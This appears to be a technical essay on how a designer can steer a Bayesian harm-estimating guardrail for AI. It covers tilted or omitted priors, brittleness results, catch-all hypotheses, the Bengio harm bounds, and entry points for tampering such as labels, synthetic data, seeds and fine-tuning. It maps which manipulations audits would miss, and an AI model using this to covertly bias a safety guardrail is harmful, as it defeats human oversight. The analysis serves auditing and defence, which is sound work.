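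Simplicity gives even less guidance when two hypotheses differ only in a number. Suppose T allows thresholds from 1 to 100 grams. A prior that is uniform over the logarithm of the threshold gives the ranges 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 equal weight, as in the baseline. A prior that is uniform over the threshold itself gives T2 only 9 of the 99 grams, so the probability of harm is 9%. If the designer also raises the upper limit to 1,000 grams, the probability falls to 0.9%, slightly lower than with the 99-to-1 tilt. Each choice looks like routine modelling, and none changes the fit as long as the total weight of T stays the same.

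*Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* proposes deriving all the weights from a single distribution over the parameters. The posterior probability of T would then equal the sum of those of T1 and T2, so a designer could not inflate T by listing it as two hypotheses. But the uniform and logarithmic priors both satisfy this rule, and it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Limited computing power may add another bias. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected that approximate inference would give too little weight to hypotheses whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, especially if the extra computation was not needed to explain the data. Suppose the damage under T2 comes from interactions between soil species that begin only at high densities. Simulating those interactions would not help explain the trials, so T2 could lose weight even if nobody intended it.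 A designer might also cause this deliberately by limiting the computing power.

It is also debatable how far simplicity should count as a guide to the truth on such questions. The usual defence is that simple hypotheses have a good record of predicting new observations. W. V. Quine suggested, as a deeper reason, that natural selection may have favoured people whose sense of which things are alike led them to successful predictions. Both arguments rely on cases where observations later showed who was right, so they give much less support to preferring one untested threshold to another because it is seven bits simpler.

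Simplicity can therefore settle comparisons in which one hypothesis needs tens or hundreds of extra bits. But the designer still chooses the language, and the scale and range of every unknown number. Those choices can easily shift the odds by a few bits, enough to move the answer from 0.5 to 0.01 on a query the data don't bear on.

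## How small a change in the prior can reverse an answer

In some versions of the bacterium example, the designer moved half the prior weight to get the answer they wanted. Someone who already knows the trial results can do almost as well by moving 0.1% of it. Robust Bayesian analysis computes the lowest and highest answers that a set of priors produces, so it can show how far a change of a given size in the prior could move an answer.

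### The range of possible answers

A common choice of set is the contamination class, which contains every mixture of the form

(1 − e) × P + e × Q.

As before, P is the baseline prior and e is a share of the weight. Q can be any prior, so the class includes every change a tamperer could make with that share.

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give an exact formula for the range, which they credit to the statistician Peter Huber. If each hypothesis makes a statement A either true or false, the tamperer maximizes the probability of A by putting all of Q on the hypothesis that best fits the data among those that make A true. The formula uses p, the baseline posterior probability of A, and r(A), the likelihood of that hypothesis divided by m(P), the probability the baseline predictor gave to the data.

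The baseline part of the mixture contributes (1 − e) × m(P) to the probability of the data, and a fraction p of this belongs to A. The added part contributes e × r(A) × m(P), all of which belongs to A. Dividing A's contribution by the total, and writing k for e/(1 − e), gives

highest probability of A = (p + k × r(A)) / (1 + k × r(A)).

For the lowest probability, the tamperer puts Q on the best-fitting hypothesis that makes A false:

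lowest probability of A = p / (1 + k × r(not A)).

In the bacterium example, A is the statement that the release does harm, and p is 0.5. T had a prior of 2⁻²⁰, so T1 and T2 each give the trial results 2²⁰ times the probability that the baseline predictor gave them, and both values of r are 2²⁰. The table compares this case with one in which T has a prior of 1/2, so r is 2.

| Share e that may change | Range if T's prior is 2⁻²⁰ | Range if T's prior is 0.5 |
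|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.9995 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.000004 to 0.999996 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

When T's prior is 2⁻²⁰, one part in 21,000 of the weight is enough to lower the probability of harm to 0.01. Moving 0.1% of the weight to T1 also improves the fit to the trial results by 10 bits.

Some analysts restrict Q to priors they find plausible, as *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) does, following the statistician James Berger. This restriction would not help here, because a prior that favours T1 is not obviously implausible.

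### When a small share matters

The factor r measures how unexpected the data were under the baseline prior. Al-Labadi and Evans connect it to prior-data conflict, which occurs when the truth lies in a region where the prior put little weight. They show that the inferences they study are robust when there is no such conflict, but may not be otherwise.

Prior-data conflict is of limited use to an auditor as a warning sign, because a predictor with a broad hypothesis space will often show it. Under a prior based on description length, a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to write starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If T were such a hypothesis, a share of one in 10²⁹⁸ would produce the same range as 0.001 does in the table. A predictor that can learn complicated truths from a broad prior is therefore sensitive to very small changes in that prior.

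Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a guarantee of stability that depends on the same factor. He measures the distance between two priors by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the largest likelihood of any hypothesis is scaled to 1, and Z is the probability of the data under the baseline on that scale, then

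distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors.

In the bacterium example, 2/Z is about two million, so the two priors would have to agree to within about 5 parts in a billion to guarantee that the answer changes by less than 0.01. Such guarantees are more useful against small accidental errors. According to *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025), researchers have used one to bound the error in posteriors they approximated with a neural network.

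An answer about a rare event can be sensitive to the prior even when the data are not surprising. In the comparison by Owhadi and colleagues described earlier, a bell curve gives a value six or more standard deviations from the mean a probability of about 2 in a billion. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can make it as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. If the hypothesis space contains only bell curves, more data will lead the predictor to the right mean and standard deviation, but it will still give such extreme values a probability of about 2 in a billion, whatever the true tails look like.

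Now suppose a hypothesis with fatter tails fits the data equally well and gives the extreme value a probability of 1 in 10,000. With only 1% of the weight, it raises the predictor's answer to about one in a million, roughly 500 times the bell curve's figure. A designer who moved that 1% back to the bell curve would undo the increase without changing how well the predictor fits the data.

A change in the prior can also look small by one measure and large by another. Moving 0.1% of the total weight to T1 multiplies T1's weight by about 2,000. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes a stricter set of priors, the density ratio class, which limits changes in the odds between events. If the odds between T1 and T2 could change by at most a factor of 4, the answer would stay between 0.2 and 0.8, however surprising the data were. An auditor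 should therefore compare the weights of individual hypotheses as well as the total difference between two priors.

### Brittleness

In the bacterium example, a share far below one in a million hardly changes the answer. Owhadi and colleagues found conditions under which even arbitrarily small changes can matter, and they call this extreme sensitivity brittleness.

An instrument records measurements on a continuous scale, such as lengths or temperatures, to a finite precision. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution for the measurements. The analyst wants to estimate some feature of the true distribution, such as its average or the chance that a value exceeds a safety limit. The analyst may replace each hypothesis with a slightly different one, as long as no event's probability changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

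According to their theorem, however small the tolerance, sufficiently precise measurements make the answer brittle. The replacements can then push the posterior answer at least as low as the lowest value the original hypotheses allowed, or at least as high as the highest. The precision required depends on the tolerance but not on the number of measurements, so collecting more data at that precision does not help. The main condition, which most standard statistical models meet, is that no original hypothesis concentrates its probability on single points.

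In a small example, each hypothesis is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, labelled by a number θ. Most of the probability lies near 1 when θ is close to 1, and near 0 when θ is close to 0. The prior gives every θ equal weight, so the expected average is 0.5. A single measurement of 0.5 does not change it.

Now suppose the analyst cuts a gap around 0.5 into every hypothesis with θ below 0.999, reducing the probability inside the gap to about a billionth of its former value. The gap is so narrow that each hypothesis hardly changes. But the measurement falls inside the gap, so the data almost rule out every hypothesis that has it. That leaves only those with θ of at least 0.999, and the posterior average jumps to nearly 1. If the analyst instead cuts the gap into all but the hypotheses with the lowest θ, the average falls to nearly 0.

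Brittleness can also arise when the analyst specifies much of the prior but not all of it. In Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, an analyst estimates the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The analyst fixes the prior on the distribution's first several moments (its average, the average of its squared values, and so on) and leaves the rest open. However many moments the analyst fixes, the possible posterior answers spread towards the whole range from 0 to 1 as the measurements become more precise.

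In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, Owhadi and Scovel (2018) derived a bound for a version of this problem in which the prior estimate is 0.5. If the analyst fixes only the average, the bound guarantees that some prior gives a posterior estimate of at least 0.9 once the measurement is precise to about one part in a million. If the analyst fixes five moments, the guarantee holds only at about one part in 10²³, which is finer than any ordinary instrument can achieve. The bound gives a precision that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so brittleness might also occur with less precise measurements.

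Small errors in the prior or the model change the answer much less when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. In the bag-of-coins example, suppose the bag holds 101 "fair" coins that actually land tails 51% of the time, but the reasoner thinks it holds 99 that land tails 50% of the time. After ten heads, the reasoner gives the unfair coin a probability of 0.91, and the correct figure is about 0.93. Owhadi and colleagues describe Bayesian inference as robust in such cases.

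The same mechanism could still operate in a predictor that learns from text, even though text is not continuous. The number of possible paragraphs of a given length is finite, but so large that almost any hypothesis gives a particular paragraph a tiny probability. A designer could cut that probability by a factor of a billion while barely changing the hypothesis, as measured by total variation distance.

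### Objections to the worst cases

The analyst has to build these priors around the data, and a critic might dismiss them for that reason. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. In their view, rejecting only priors that depend on the data "too much" would be circular, because the degree of dependence determines the degree of brittleness. They also accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness. The objection is reasonable when the concern is honest error, since nobody would cut a gap in exactly the right place by accident, but a designer who wants to steer the answer would do so deliberately.

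Another objection is that such priors look unnatural and give the observed data a very low probability. In the example with the gap, the altered predictor fits the single measurement about 20 bits worse than the original, so an auditor who checked the log loss would probably notice. Owhadi and colleagues respond by limiting how much the probability of the data can vary between hypotheses. In their example, the highest possible answer before seeing the data is 0.5. If every hypothesis gives the data a probability within a factor of 2 of some reference value, the answer can reach 0.8 afterwards. With a factor of 10, it can reach 0.99, even though the predictor's fit is still within 3.3 bits of the reference.

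A factor of 1 would make the answer robust, but the data could not change it. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. Small differences also add up over many records. If each record's probability may vary by 1% either way, 500 records can let the answer reach 0.99995.

The most technical dispute is over what counts as a small change. Total variation is barely affected by a large relative change in the probability of a very unlikely event, and the observed data are often such an event. Sprungk instead measures the change in the log-likelihood of the observed data, averaged over the prior. By that measure, cutting the gap is a large change, because it lowers the log-likelihood of almost every hypothesis by about 30 bits. His stability results and the brittleness theorem are therefore compatible.

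Statisticians could also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits of loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. Owhadi and colleagues object that nobody can verify closeness in this sense from a finite set of measurements. The divergence is also infinite between most pairs of distributions over functions, and engineers often need such distributions.

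Sullivan (2017), in *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors*, shows that under suitable conditions the posterior changes smoothly with the data and the likelihood. But he calls its dependence on the prior "a subtle topic", especially when none of the hypotheses is true. Using the data at a coarser resolution may help, though when he wrote, it was not known whether this gives robust answers in general.

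### Choosing the prior before or after the data

Steering depends heavily on whether the designer fixes the prior before or after seeing the data. The gap in the brittleness example has to lie where the measurement falls. If the designer cuts a narrow gap beforehand, the measurement will probably fall outside it and the answer will hardly change.

The same is true of the bacterium. Suppose there are about a million hypotheses like T, each with a harmless and a harmful version, and the designer must choose the prior before the trials. Putting 0.1% of the weight on one harmless version would add at most 0.0014 bits to the loss, but the designer would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one. Spreading the 0.1% across all the harmless versions would lower the probability of harm only from 0.5 to 0.4995. Lowering it to 0.01 this way would take 98% of the weight, compared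 with one part in 21,000 for a designer who knows the results. Anyone with a baseline prior could easily spot the 98% change.

This is a strong reason to make developers commit to a prior in advance. But most of the records that an AI predictor learns from exist before anyone starts building it, so a developer could tune the prior to those records and still publish it before training begins. Committing in advance fully protects against such tuning only for observations that nobody could have known when the developer fixed the prior.

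A designer who knows or suspects the truth can steer the answer without knowing the exact data. In *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2014) treat the data as random, so that nobody can fit the prior to a particular sample. They find that, as data accumulate, the posterior is robust to changes in the prior that are small in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but not to changes that are small only in total variation. Sprungk describes a change that is small only in total variation. If the prior spreads its weight over a continuous range, a designer can remove a small region around the true value while moving almost no weight. As the data grow, the original predictor converges on the truth, while the altered one becomes increasingly confident in some other value.

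## Leaving rival hypotheses out

A designer can also remove an unwelcome hypothesis by giving it a prior of zero or leaving it out of the hypothesis space. At first the answers may be almost the same as under a very low prior, but the difference becomes apparent when new evidence arrives.

### Low priors and zero priors

Suppose the designer in the bacterium example gives T2, the hypothesis that the release does harm, a prior of 1 in 10,000, and gives T1 the rest. The company then runs six trials at 5 grams, and all six plots show damage. Drought sometimes damages plots too, so the damage does not refute T1, but each damaged plot is ten times as likely under T2. Together, the six results are a million times as likely under T2. The odds for T2 rise from about 1:10,000 to about 100:1, a probability of 0.99.

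If T2 had a prior of zero, multiplying that prior by a million would still give zero. The predictor would go on attributing the damage to drought even after sixty more damaged plots. If the prior were even one in 10³⁰, about 100 bits of evidence in its favor would bring T2 to even odds.

Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the advice to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended giving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If you gave it zero, you would not believe it even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

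For a quantity on a continuous scale, such as the bacterium's damage threshold, any exact value normally has a probability of zero. The rule then requires giving some weight to every range of possible values, however narrow. Owhadi and colleagues note that a predictor following this rule will converge on the right answer under suitable conditions if it has finitely many unknown quantities and its hypothesis space contains the truth. With infinitely many unknowns, convergence can depend on subtle technical details.

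Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the truth. Cromwell's rule and the 2026 specification's requirement of positive weights do not guarantee it, since both apply only to hypotheses already in the space. According to Owhadi and colleagues, analysts can detect gross violations in advance but usually cannot be sure that there are none. If the truth is missing, the posterior typically concentrates on whichever hypothesis best predicts the data, and that hypothesis may be badly wrong about anything the data do not cover.

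### Merging of opinions

Bayesians often answer complaints about subjective priors by pointing out that shared evidence brings people's views together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version of this in 1962. Suppose two predictors with different priors observe the same endless stream of data, and they initially assign probabilities P and Q to the events that might occur in it. If every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then with probability 1 according to Q, the largest gap between their updated probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero.

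QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates how opinions merge using a simulated coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One agent starts by expecting 11% heads and the other 89%, but neither rules out any range of values for the coin's chance of heads. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. They still disagree more about the long run, where the largest gap between their probabilities has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

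If neither predictor rules out anything the other allows, both should expect their predictions to merge. Removing T2 from one predictor changes this. Everything the steered predictor considers possible is also possible under the baseline, so the steered predictor assigns probability 1 to eventual agreement. The baseline predictor has no such guarantee, because if T2 is true, a long series of trials at 5 grams could show a rate of damage that the steered predictor had ruled out.

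Two parties may never agree even if both give some probability to every finite sequence of observations. This happens, for example, when one is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other is certain that it lands heads 40% of the time.

The theorem is also limited to events in the data stream. If the company only runs trials at 1 gram, two predictors can agree about every future trial and still disagree about the release. Merging is therefore a poor defence against steering on queries the data don't settle, even when no hypothesis has been left out.

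### When an omission leaves a trace

An auditor may be able to detect an omission from the loss. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior p and a posterior w under the baseline. The designer removes it and shares its weight among the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their priors. Those hypotheses supplied a fraction 1 − w of the probability that the baseline gave to the data, and their priors have now grown by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Therefore

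loss(new) − loss(baseline) = log₂((1 − p)/(1 − w)).

Leaving out a hypothesis worsens the fit only if its posterior probability w is larger than its prior probability p, which means that it predicted the data better than the baseline as a whole. Removing a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1% and a posterior of 99.9% adds about 10 bits to the loss. If the evidence for the hypothesis is much stronger, removing it can add hundreds or thousands of bits.

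T2 had a baseline prior of 2⁻²¹ and a posterior of one half after the trials at 1 gram, so removing it in this way would add 1 bit to the loss. Moving all of T2's weight to T1 instead would leave the loss unchanged, as the 99-to-1 split did.

Omitting a hypothesis can also make the posterior unstable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a fair coin and a predictor that allows only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the hypotheses give heads a probability of 60% and 40%, each head multiplies the odds for the first by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a lead of twelve heads makes the odds about 130 to 1, and a later lead of twelve tails reverses them. Such leads keep recurring both ways, so the posterior never settles. In the long run, the predictor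 also loses about 0.03 bits more per flip than one that included the fair-coin hypothesis.

An auditor tracking the posterior over time would probably notice these reversals. Removing T2 causes no reversals as long as the trials stay at 1 gram.

### The catch-all

Cromwell's rule does not help with hypotheses that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of and missed alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well, some of which later scientists accepted. He concluded that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too, at least in fundamental theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a related doubt a century earlier, when he asked whether anyone could claim that light had to be either particles or a wave.

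One response is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. This makes the list complete, but the catch-all is hard to use in Bayes' rule because nobody knows how probable the data would be if it were true. The likelihood of a hypothesis that covers several possibilities is normally the average of their likelihoods, weighted by their priors. The catch-all covers every possibility that nobody has described. Some of these would make the results of the bacterium trials almost certain, others would make them almost impossible, and there is no agreed way to weight them.

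*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) traces the catch-all back to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that it should have no numerical prior. John Earman (1992) discussed using it as a reservoir of probability, from which each new hypothesis takes its weight so that the older hypotheses keep theirs. He was not satisfied with this, partly because later hypotheses would start with less and less. If the catch-all began with 10% and each new hypothesis took half of what was left, the tenth would start with only about 0.01%. He also doubted that the procedure could describe scientific revolutions, which may change the whole range of possibilities.

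Wenmackers and Romeijn developed Shimony's suggestion into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector believes that 1% of dishes are infected in kitchens that take precautions and 20% in kitchens that do not. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ in a careful kitchen and 0.00032 in a careless one, so if she began with equal priors, the odds are now 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. But five positives would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, and she begins to suspect that her test strips were contaminated.

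Contaminated strips would make five positives certain. An ordinary Bayesian predictor that had not listed this possibility would give it a probability of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn instead include a catch-all from the start, with an unknown prior t and an unknown likelihood x. Let p(H) be the prior that a listed hypothesis H would have had without the catch-all, and L(H) its likelihood. Its posterior is

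(1 − t) × p(H) × L(H) / m,

where m is the total probability of the data:

m = (1 − t) × (sum of p × L over the listed hypotheses) + t × x.

Nobody can calculate m, but both m and 1 − t cancel when the inspector compares two listed hypotheses. She can therefore add the new hypothesis with the same prior as each of the others, without changing the odds between the two old ones. Contaminated strips are then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

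The drawback is that the inspector can only say how probable each hypothesis is on the assumption that the true one is on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, but it is serious for a guardrail, because a probability of harm that assumes the list is complete may be too low.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) points out that the proposal also fails to preserve the usual guarantee that a Bayesian will come to agree with the true hypothesis. Someone could keep adding false hypotheses made to fit the past data perfectly, and each would get full credit for that fit. The paper restores a version of the guarantee, partly by assuming that a new hypothesis gave the past data the same probability as the predictor itself did. The contaminated-strips hypothesis would then get no credit for the five positives and could gain support only from new tests. This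 assumption would also make it harder to steer a predictor by adding a tailor-made hypothesis, but it would slow the acceptance of a correct hypothesis that someone thought of late.

### Steering with the catch-all

A guardrail designer who wants a single probability of harm must choose numbers for the catch-all. If w is its posterior weight, the predictor's answer is

(1 − w) × harm under the listed hypotheses + w × harm under the catch-all.

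Suppose the listed hypotheses together give harm a probability of 0.1%. The table shows the answer for several choices.

| Posterior weight of the catch-all | Harm under it 0.1% | Harm under it 10% | Harm under it 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |

With a guardrail threshold of 1%, a designer could allow the action by choosing a weight of 5% and a harm of 10%, or block it by raising either number to the next value in the table. Changing the harm doesn't affect the fit, because the data contain no observations of it.

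A designer can also steer less obviously, through the likelihood assumed for the catch-all. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 10%, and the listed hypotheses correctly predicted, with near certainty, that none of 20 plots would show damage. If the designer assumes that the catch-all predicted this equally well, its posterior stays at 10%. The designer could instead assume that each plot had an even chance of damage under the catch-all, which might look like a neutral way to express ignorance. The catch-all's likelihood would then be 2⁻²⁰, and its posterior would fall to about one in ten million. This choice would add only 0.15 bits to the loss.

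The catch-all can also hide an omission. A designer who removes T2 from the list can say that the catch-all still covers it, so T2 still has a nonzero prior. But if the designer assumes that harm under the catch-all is 0.1%, the predictions will leave out the damage that T2 implies.

One alternative is to report a range. If the catch-all's posterior weight is 5% and the probability of harm under it could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall probability of harm is between about 0.1% and 5.1%. Reporting a range is more honest about the uncertainty, but this range includes the guardrail threshold, and somebody still has to justify the 5%.

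### The 2024 harm bound

A 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues looks for a guardrail that would be safe even if the average over hypotheses was wrong. It compares the hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If their estimates of harm are averaged, the member who is right may be outvoted. Acting on the most pessimistic estimate would be safe, because the true probability of harm could not be higher. Some hypotheses are more plausible than others, so the paper also takes each one's posterior probability into account.

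Their simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution, and that the true hypothesis has a positive prior. For each hypothesis, multiply its posterior weight by the probability it gives to harm. Let c be the hypothesis with the largest product and t the true one, and write w for weight and h for harm. By the choice of c,

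w(c) × h(c) ≥ w(t) × h(t).

With enough data, the true hypothesis has the largest weight, so w(c) is no larger than w(t). Then h(c) is at least h(t), so the guardrail can use h(c) as an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The result does not specify how much data is enough.

Another result drops the assumptions about independence and distinct hypotheses. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction a of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm in that set. If d is the acceptable chance of failure, the guarantee requires

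a < d × prior of the true hypothesis.

With probability at least 1 − d, the true hypothesis then stays in the set at all times, and so the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. This holds because data generated by the true hypothesis are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below d times its prior is at most d.

If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable chance of failure is 1%, *a* must be below one in a million. But nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the designer has to guess how low its prior might be. Guessing very low makes the guardrail extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. When *a* was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When *a* was close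 to 1, it rejected few, and explosions were frequent.

Both rules are harder to steer than an average. Suppose harm has a 0.1% chance under T1, from some other cause, and is certain under T2. With *a* set to one in a million, the rules give the following estimates after the trials at 1 gram. The theorem for the largest product does not cover this case, because T1 and T2 predict the same results at 1 gram, but a guardrail could still apply the rule.

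| Prior odds of T1 to T2 | Average | Hypothesis with the largest product | Highest estimate in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 99 to 1 | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.11% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 million to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T2 left out | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Tilting the prior 99 to 1 brought the average close to 1% but has no effect on the other two rules. To overcome the strictest rule, the designer would need a tilt of about a million to one, which would be much harder to defend as reasonable.

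### The bound after an omission

Leaving T2 out defeats all three rules. If T2 is true and its prior is zero, the guarantee would require a to be less than zero, which no possible setting allows. Bengio and colleagues explain that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to a hypothesis space that lacks the truth. The posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness depends only on how well a hypothesis predicts the data, so T1 qualifies and the guardrail would still report 0.1%. The same failure can occur even if no one formally excludes T2, because the system that generates hypotheses may never propose it.

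Adding a catch-all hypothesis does not repair the bound. If the designer assumes harm is certain under the catch-all, the strictest rule blocks every action for as long as the catch-all stays in the set. If the designer assumes a low probability of harm, the catch-all provides no protection. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether bounds based on partial explanations could avoid the need to give positive weight to one completely correct hypothesis.

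They also describe a pair of hypotheses that would be easy to exploit. Under the first, the harm variable in the data is 1 when harm has occurred, and under the second, it is 1 when somebody has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both hypotheses predict the same data. If the recording fails, the data will tend to favour the second, because it correctly describes how the records are produced. With a small enough a, the strict rule keeps both hypotheses in the set until the first failure, so a guardrail could still block an action that would tamper with the records. If a designer had left out the first hypothesis, the predictor would fit every record but treat unrecorded harm as no harm.

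## Where a trained network's prior can be altered

The designer in the bacterium example steers the predictor by editing a list of prior weights. A trained neural network has no such list, only millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read from them what weight T2 had before the trials. The network still behaves as if it had a prior, because it answers data-silent queries even though the data did not determine the answers. Other choices determined them, and developers can make those choices in at least eight ways.

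Developers usually test a network on held-out data, records they set aside before training. In the bacterium example, these records would also come from plots with densities of up to 1 gram, so the test could not show whether the network favours T1 or T2.

### The stated prior and the proposed hypotheses

The design in the 2026 specification by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to having a readable prior. Because training aims at the posterior, the training code has to encode the prior, for instance as a penalty on long hypotheses. Any edit to that code would normally appear in its version history, but a reviewer would still have to recognise that raising an upper limit from 100 grams to 1,000 changes an answer about harm.

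A designer can also steer the answer through the Explainer, which proposes the statements that the network averages over. A hypothesis that it never proposes contributes nothing to the answer, as if its prior were zero. The rule that the Explainer must consider whether a written claim is true is only a partial safeguard. If a biologist had written that damage begins at 5 grams, the Explainer would have to consider this when explaining her paper, but not necessarily when estimating the risk of the release. The rule does not protect hypotheses that nobody has written down.

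The system can return the proposed statements along with its answer, so an auditor can see which hypotheses it considered. But the auditor would notice a missing hypothesis only by thinking of it independently.

Sampling several sets of proposals may not help. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks with unclear descriptions. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, the models wrote ten programs for each task. All ten behaved identically on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the unclear tasks, so nothing in the output suggested that the description had another reading. Drawing up to 25 samples found the intended reading more often, but the models still often missed it. They did much better when the descriptions included example inputs and outputs. An Explainer could settle on one account in the same way, although proposing scientific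 hypotheses differs from writing code.

### Labels, weights and synthetic data

Contextualization, the step that labels each record as a fact or as somebody's claim, can have the same effect as a prior of zero. Suppose a manufacturer's report states that the bacterium is harmless below 20 grams. Labeling this statement as a fact rules out T2 completely, whereas labeling it as a claim requires the predictor to account for why the manufacturer might have made it.

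Mislabelling can also weaken evidence. A damaged plot at 5 grams would refute T1 if the software recorded it as a measurement. If the software recorded it as a competitor's claim instead, it might be only four times as likely under T2 as under T1. With a prior of 99 to 1 in favour of T1, the probability of harm would rise only from 1% to about 4%.

The specification lets designers give some scientific statements a factual meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional labelling errors and recommend checks on data quality. They acknowledge that their design does not rule out attacks on the labelling software. Held-out tests would probably miss a biased labelling rule, because the same software labels the held-out records. An auditor could find it by comparing a sample of labels with the original sources.

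The training objective is a weighted average over many questions, and the designer chooses the weights. With unlimited computing power, the weights would not matter as long as they were all positive. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so it may stay inaccurate on questions where errors add little to the average loss. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.01, its expected loss on that question is 2.3 bits above the minimum. If the question has a millionth of the total weight, the average loss rises by only 0.0000023 bits.

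The specification therefore reserves a minimum share of the weight for questions about harm. The designer sets that minimum, and it applies to these questions as a group, so questions about one harm could still receive almost no weight.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using synthetic data, which are training examples generated by a program, to teach the network about interventions. A program's output counts as a factual record, but it establishes only what the program printed. A soil simulator that assumes a damage threshold above 10 grams will always report a release of 10 grams or less as harmless. The predictor can weigh the simulator's reliability if the records name it, but otherwise a thousand runs can look like a thousand field observations. A held-out set drawn from the same runs would then reward the network for learning the simulator's assumption. The developer can introduce such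 an assumption this way, and outsiders can also contaminate the text a network learns from.

### Starting points, fine-tuning and instructions

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Initialisation sets the parameters before training starts. The 2026 specification distinguishes the initial distribution of networks from the Bayesian prior, but with limited training the starting point can also influence the answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that starting with log-odds near zero (probabilities near 50%) makes a network less likely to begin with a very low probability of harm. A designer could instead start estimates of harm near 0.1%, and they might stay there on questions that training hardly affected.

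Initialisation also depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. A developer could train twenty networks with different seeds, ask each about the release, and keep the one with the lowest estimate of harm. The specification forbids choosing between saved versions of a network based on the consequences of deploying them, and allows only measures calculated from the fixed dataset. But if the developer broke this rule, the chosen network might show no sign of it. The evidence would be in the records of the nineteen discarded runs, which the developer might not have kept.

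Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a much smaller dataset. Companies use it to make chatbots more helpful, but anyone who can change the network's parameters can also use it to change particular answers. The specification says the predictor should not start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments that would fine-tune one towards the posterior. A network fine-tuned this way might keep some of the original model's leanings on questions the new data did not settle.

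Instructions added at deployment leave the network unchanged. Chatbot operators place a block of text, called a system prompt, before each conversation. A predictor's context can serve the same purpose, because every answer is conditional on it. If the surrounding software adds the statement that the damage threshold is above 10 grams, the predictor will correctly report that the release is harmless given this statement. The specification requires newly imported documents to go through contextualization, which should turn an unsupported assertion into a claim, but an insider who controls the software could bypass that step.

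The table lists who would usually control each entry point and what evidence a change could leave.

| Entry point | Usual control | Possible trace | Would held-out tests notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated prior | Research team | Version history of the code | Only if the fit gets worse |
| Proposed hypotheses | Team that trains the Explainer | Statements returned with answers | Not if the missing hypothesis is unnecessary for explaining the data |
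| Fact-or-claim labels | Data engineers | Labels that differ from the sources | Probably not, if the same rules label the test data |
| Weighting of questions | Training team | Training settings | Barely, if the test uses the same weights |
| Synthetic data | Data engineers or suppliers | Generating program and its output | Not if the test data share its assumptions |
| Architecture and initialisation | Research team | Code, seeds and discarded runs | Not if the scores are equal |
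| Fine-tuning | Anyone able to change the parameters | Altered parameters and extra training data | Only if it affects the tested answers |
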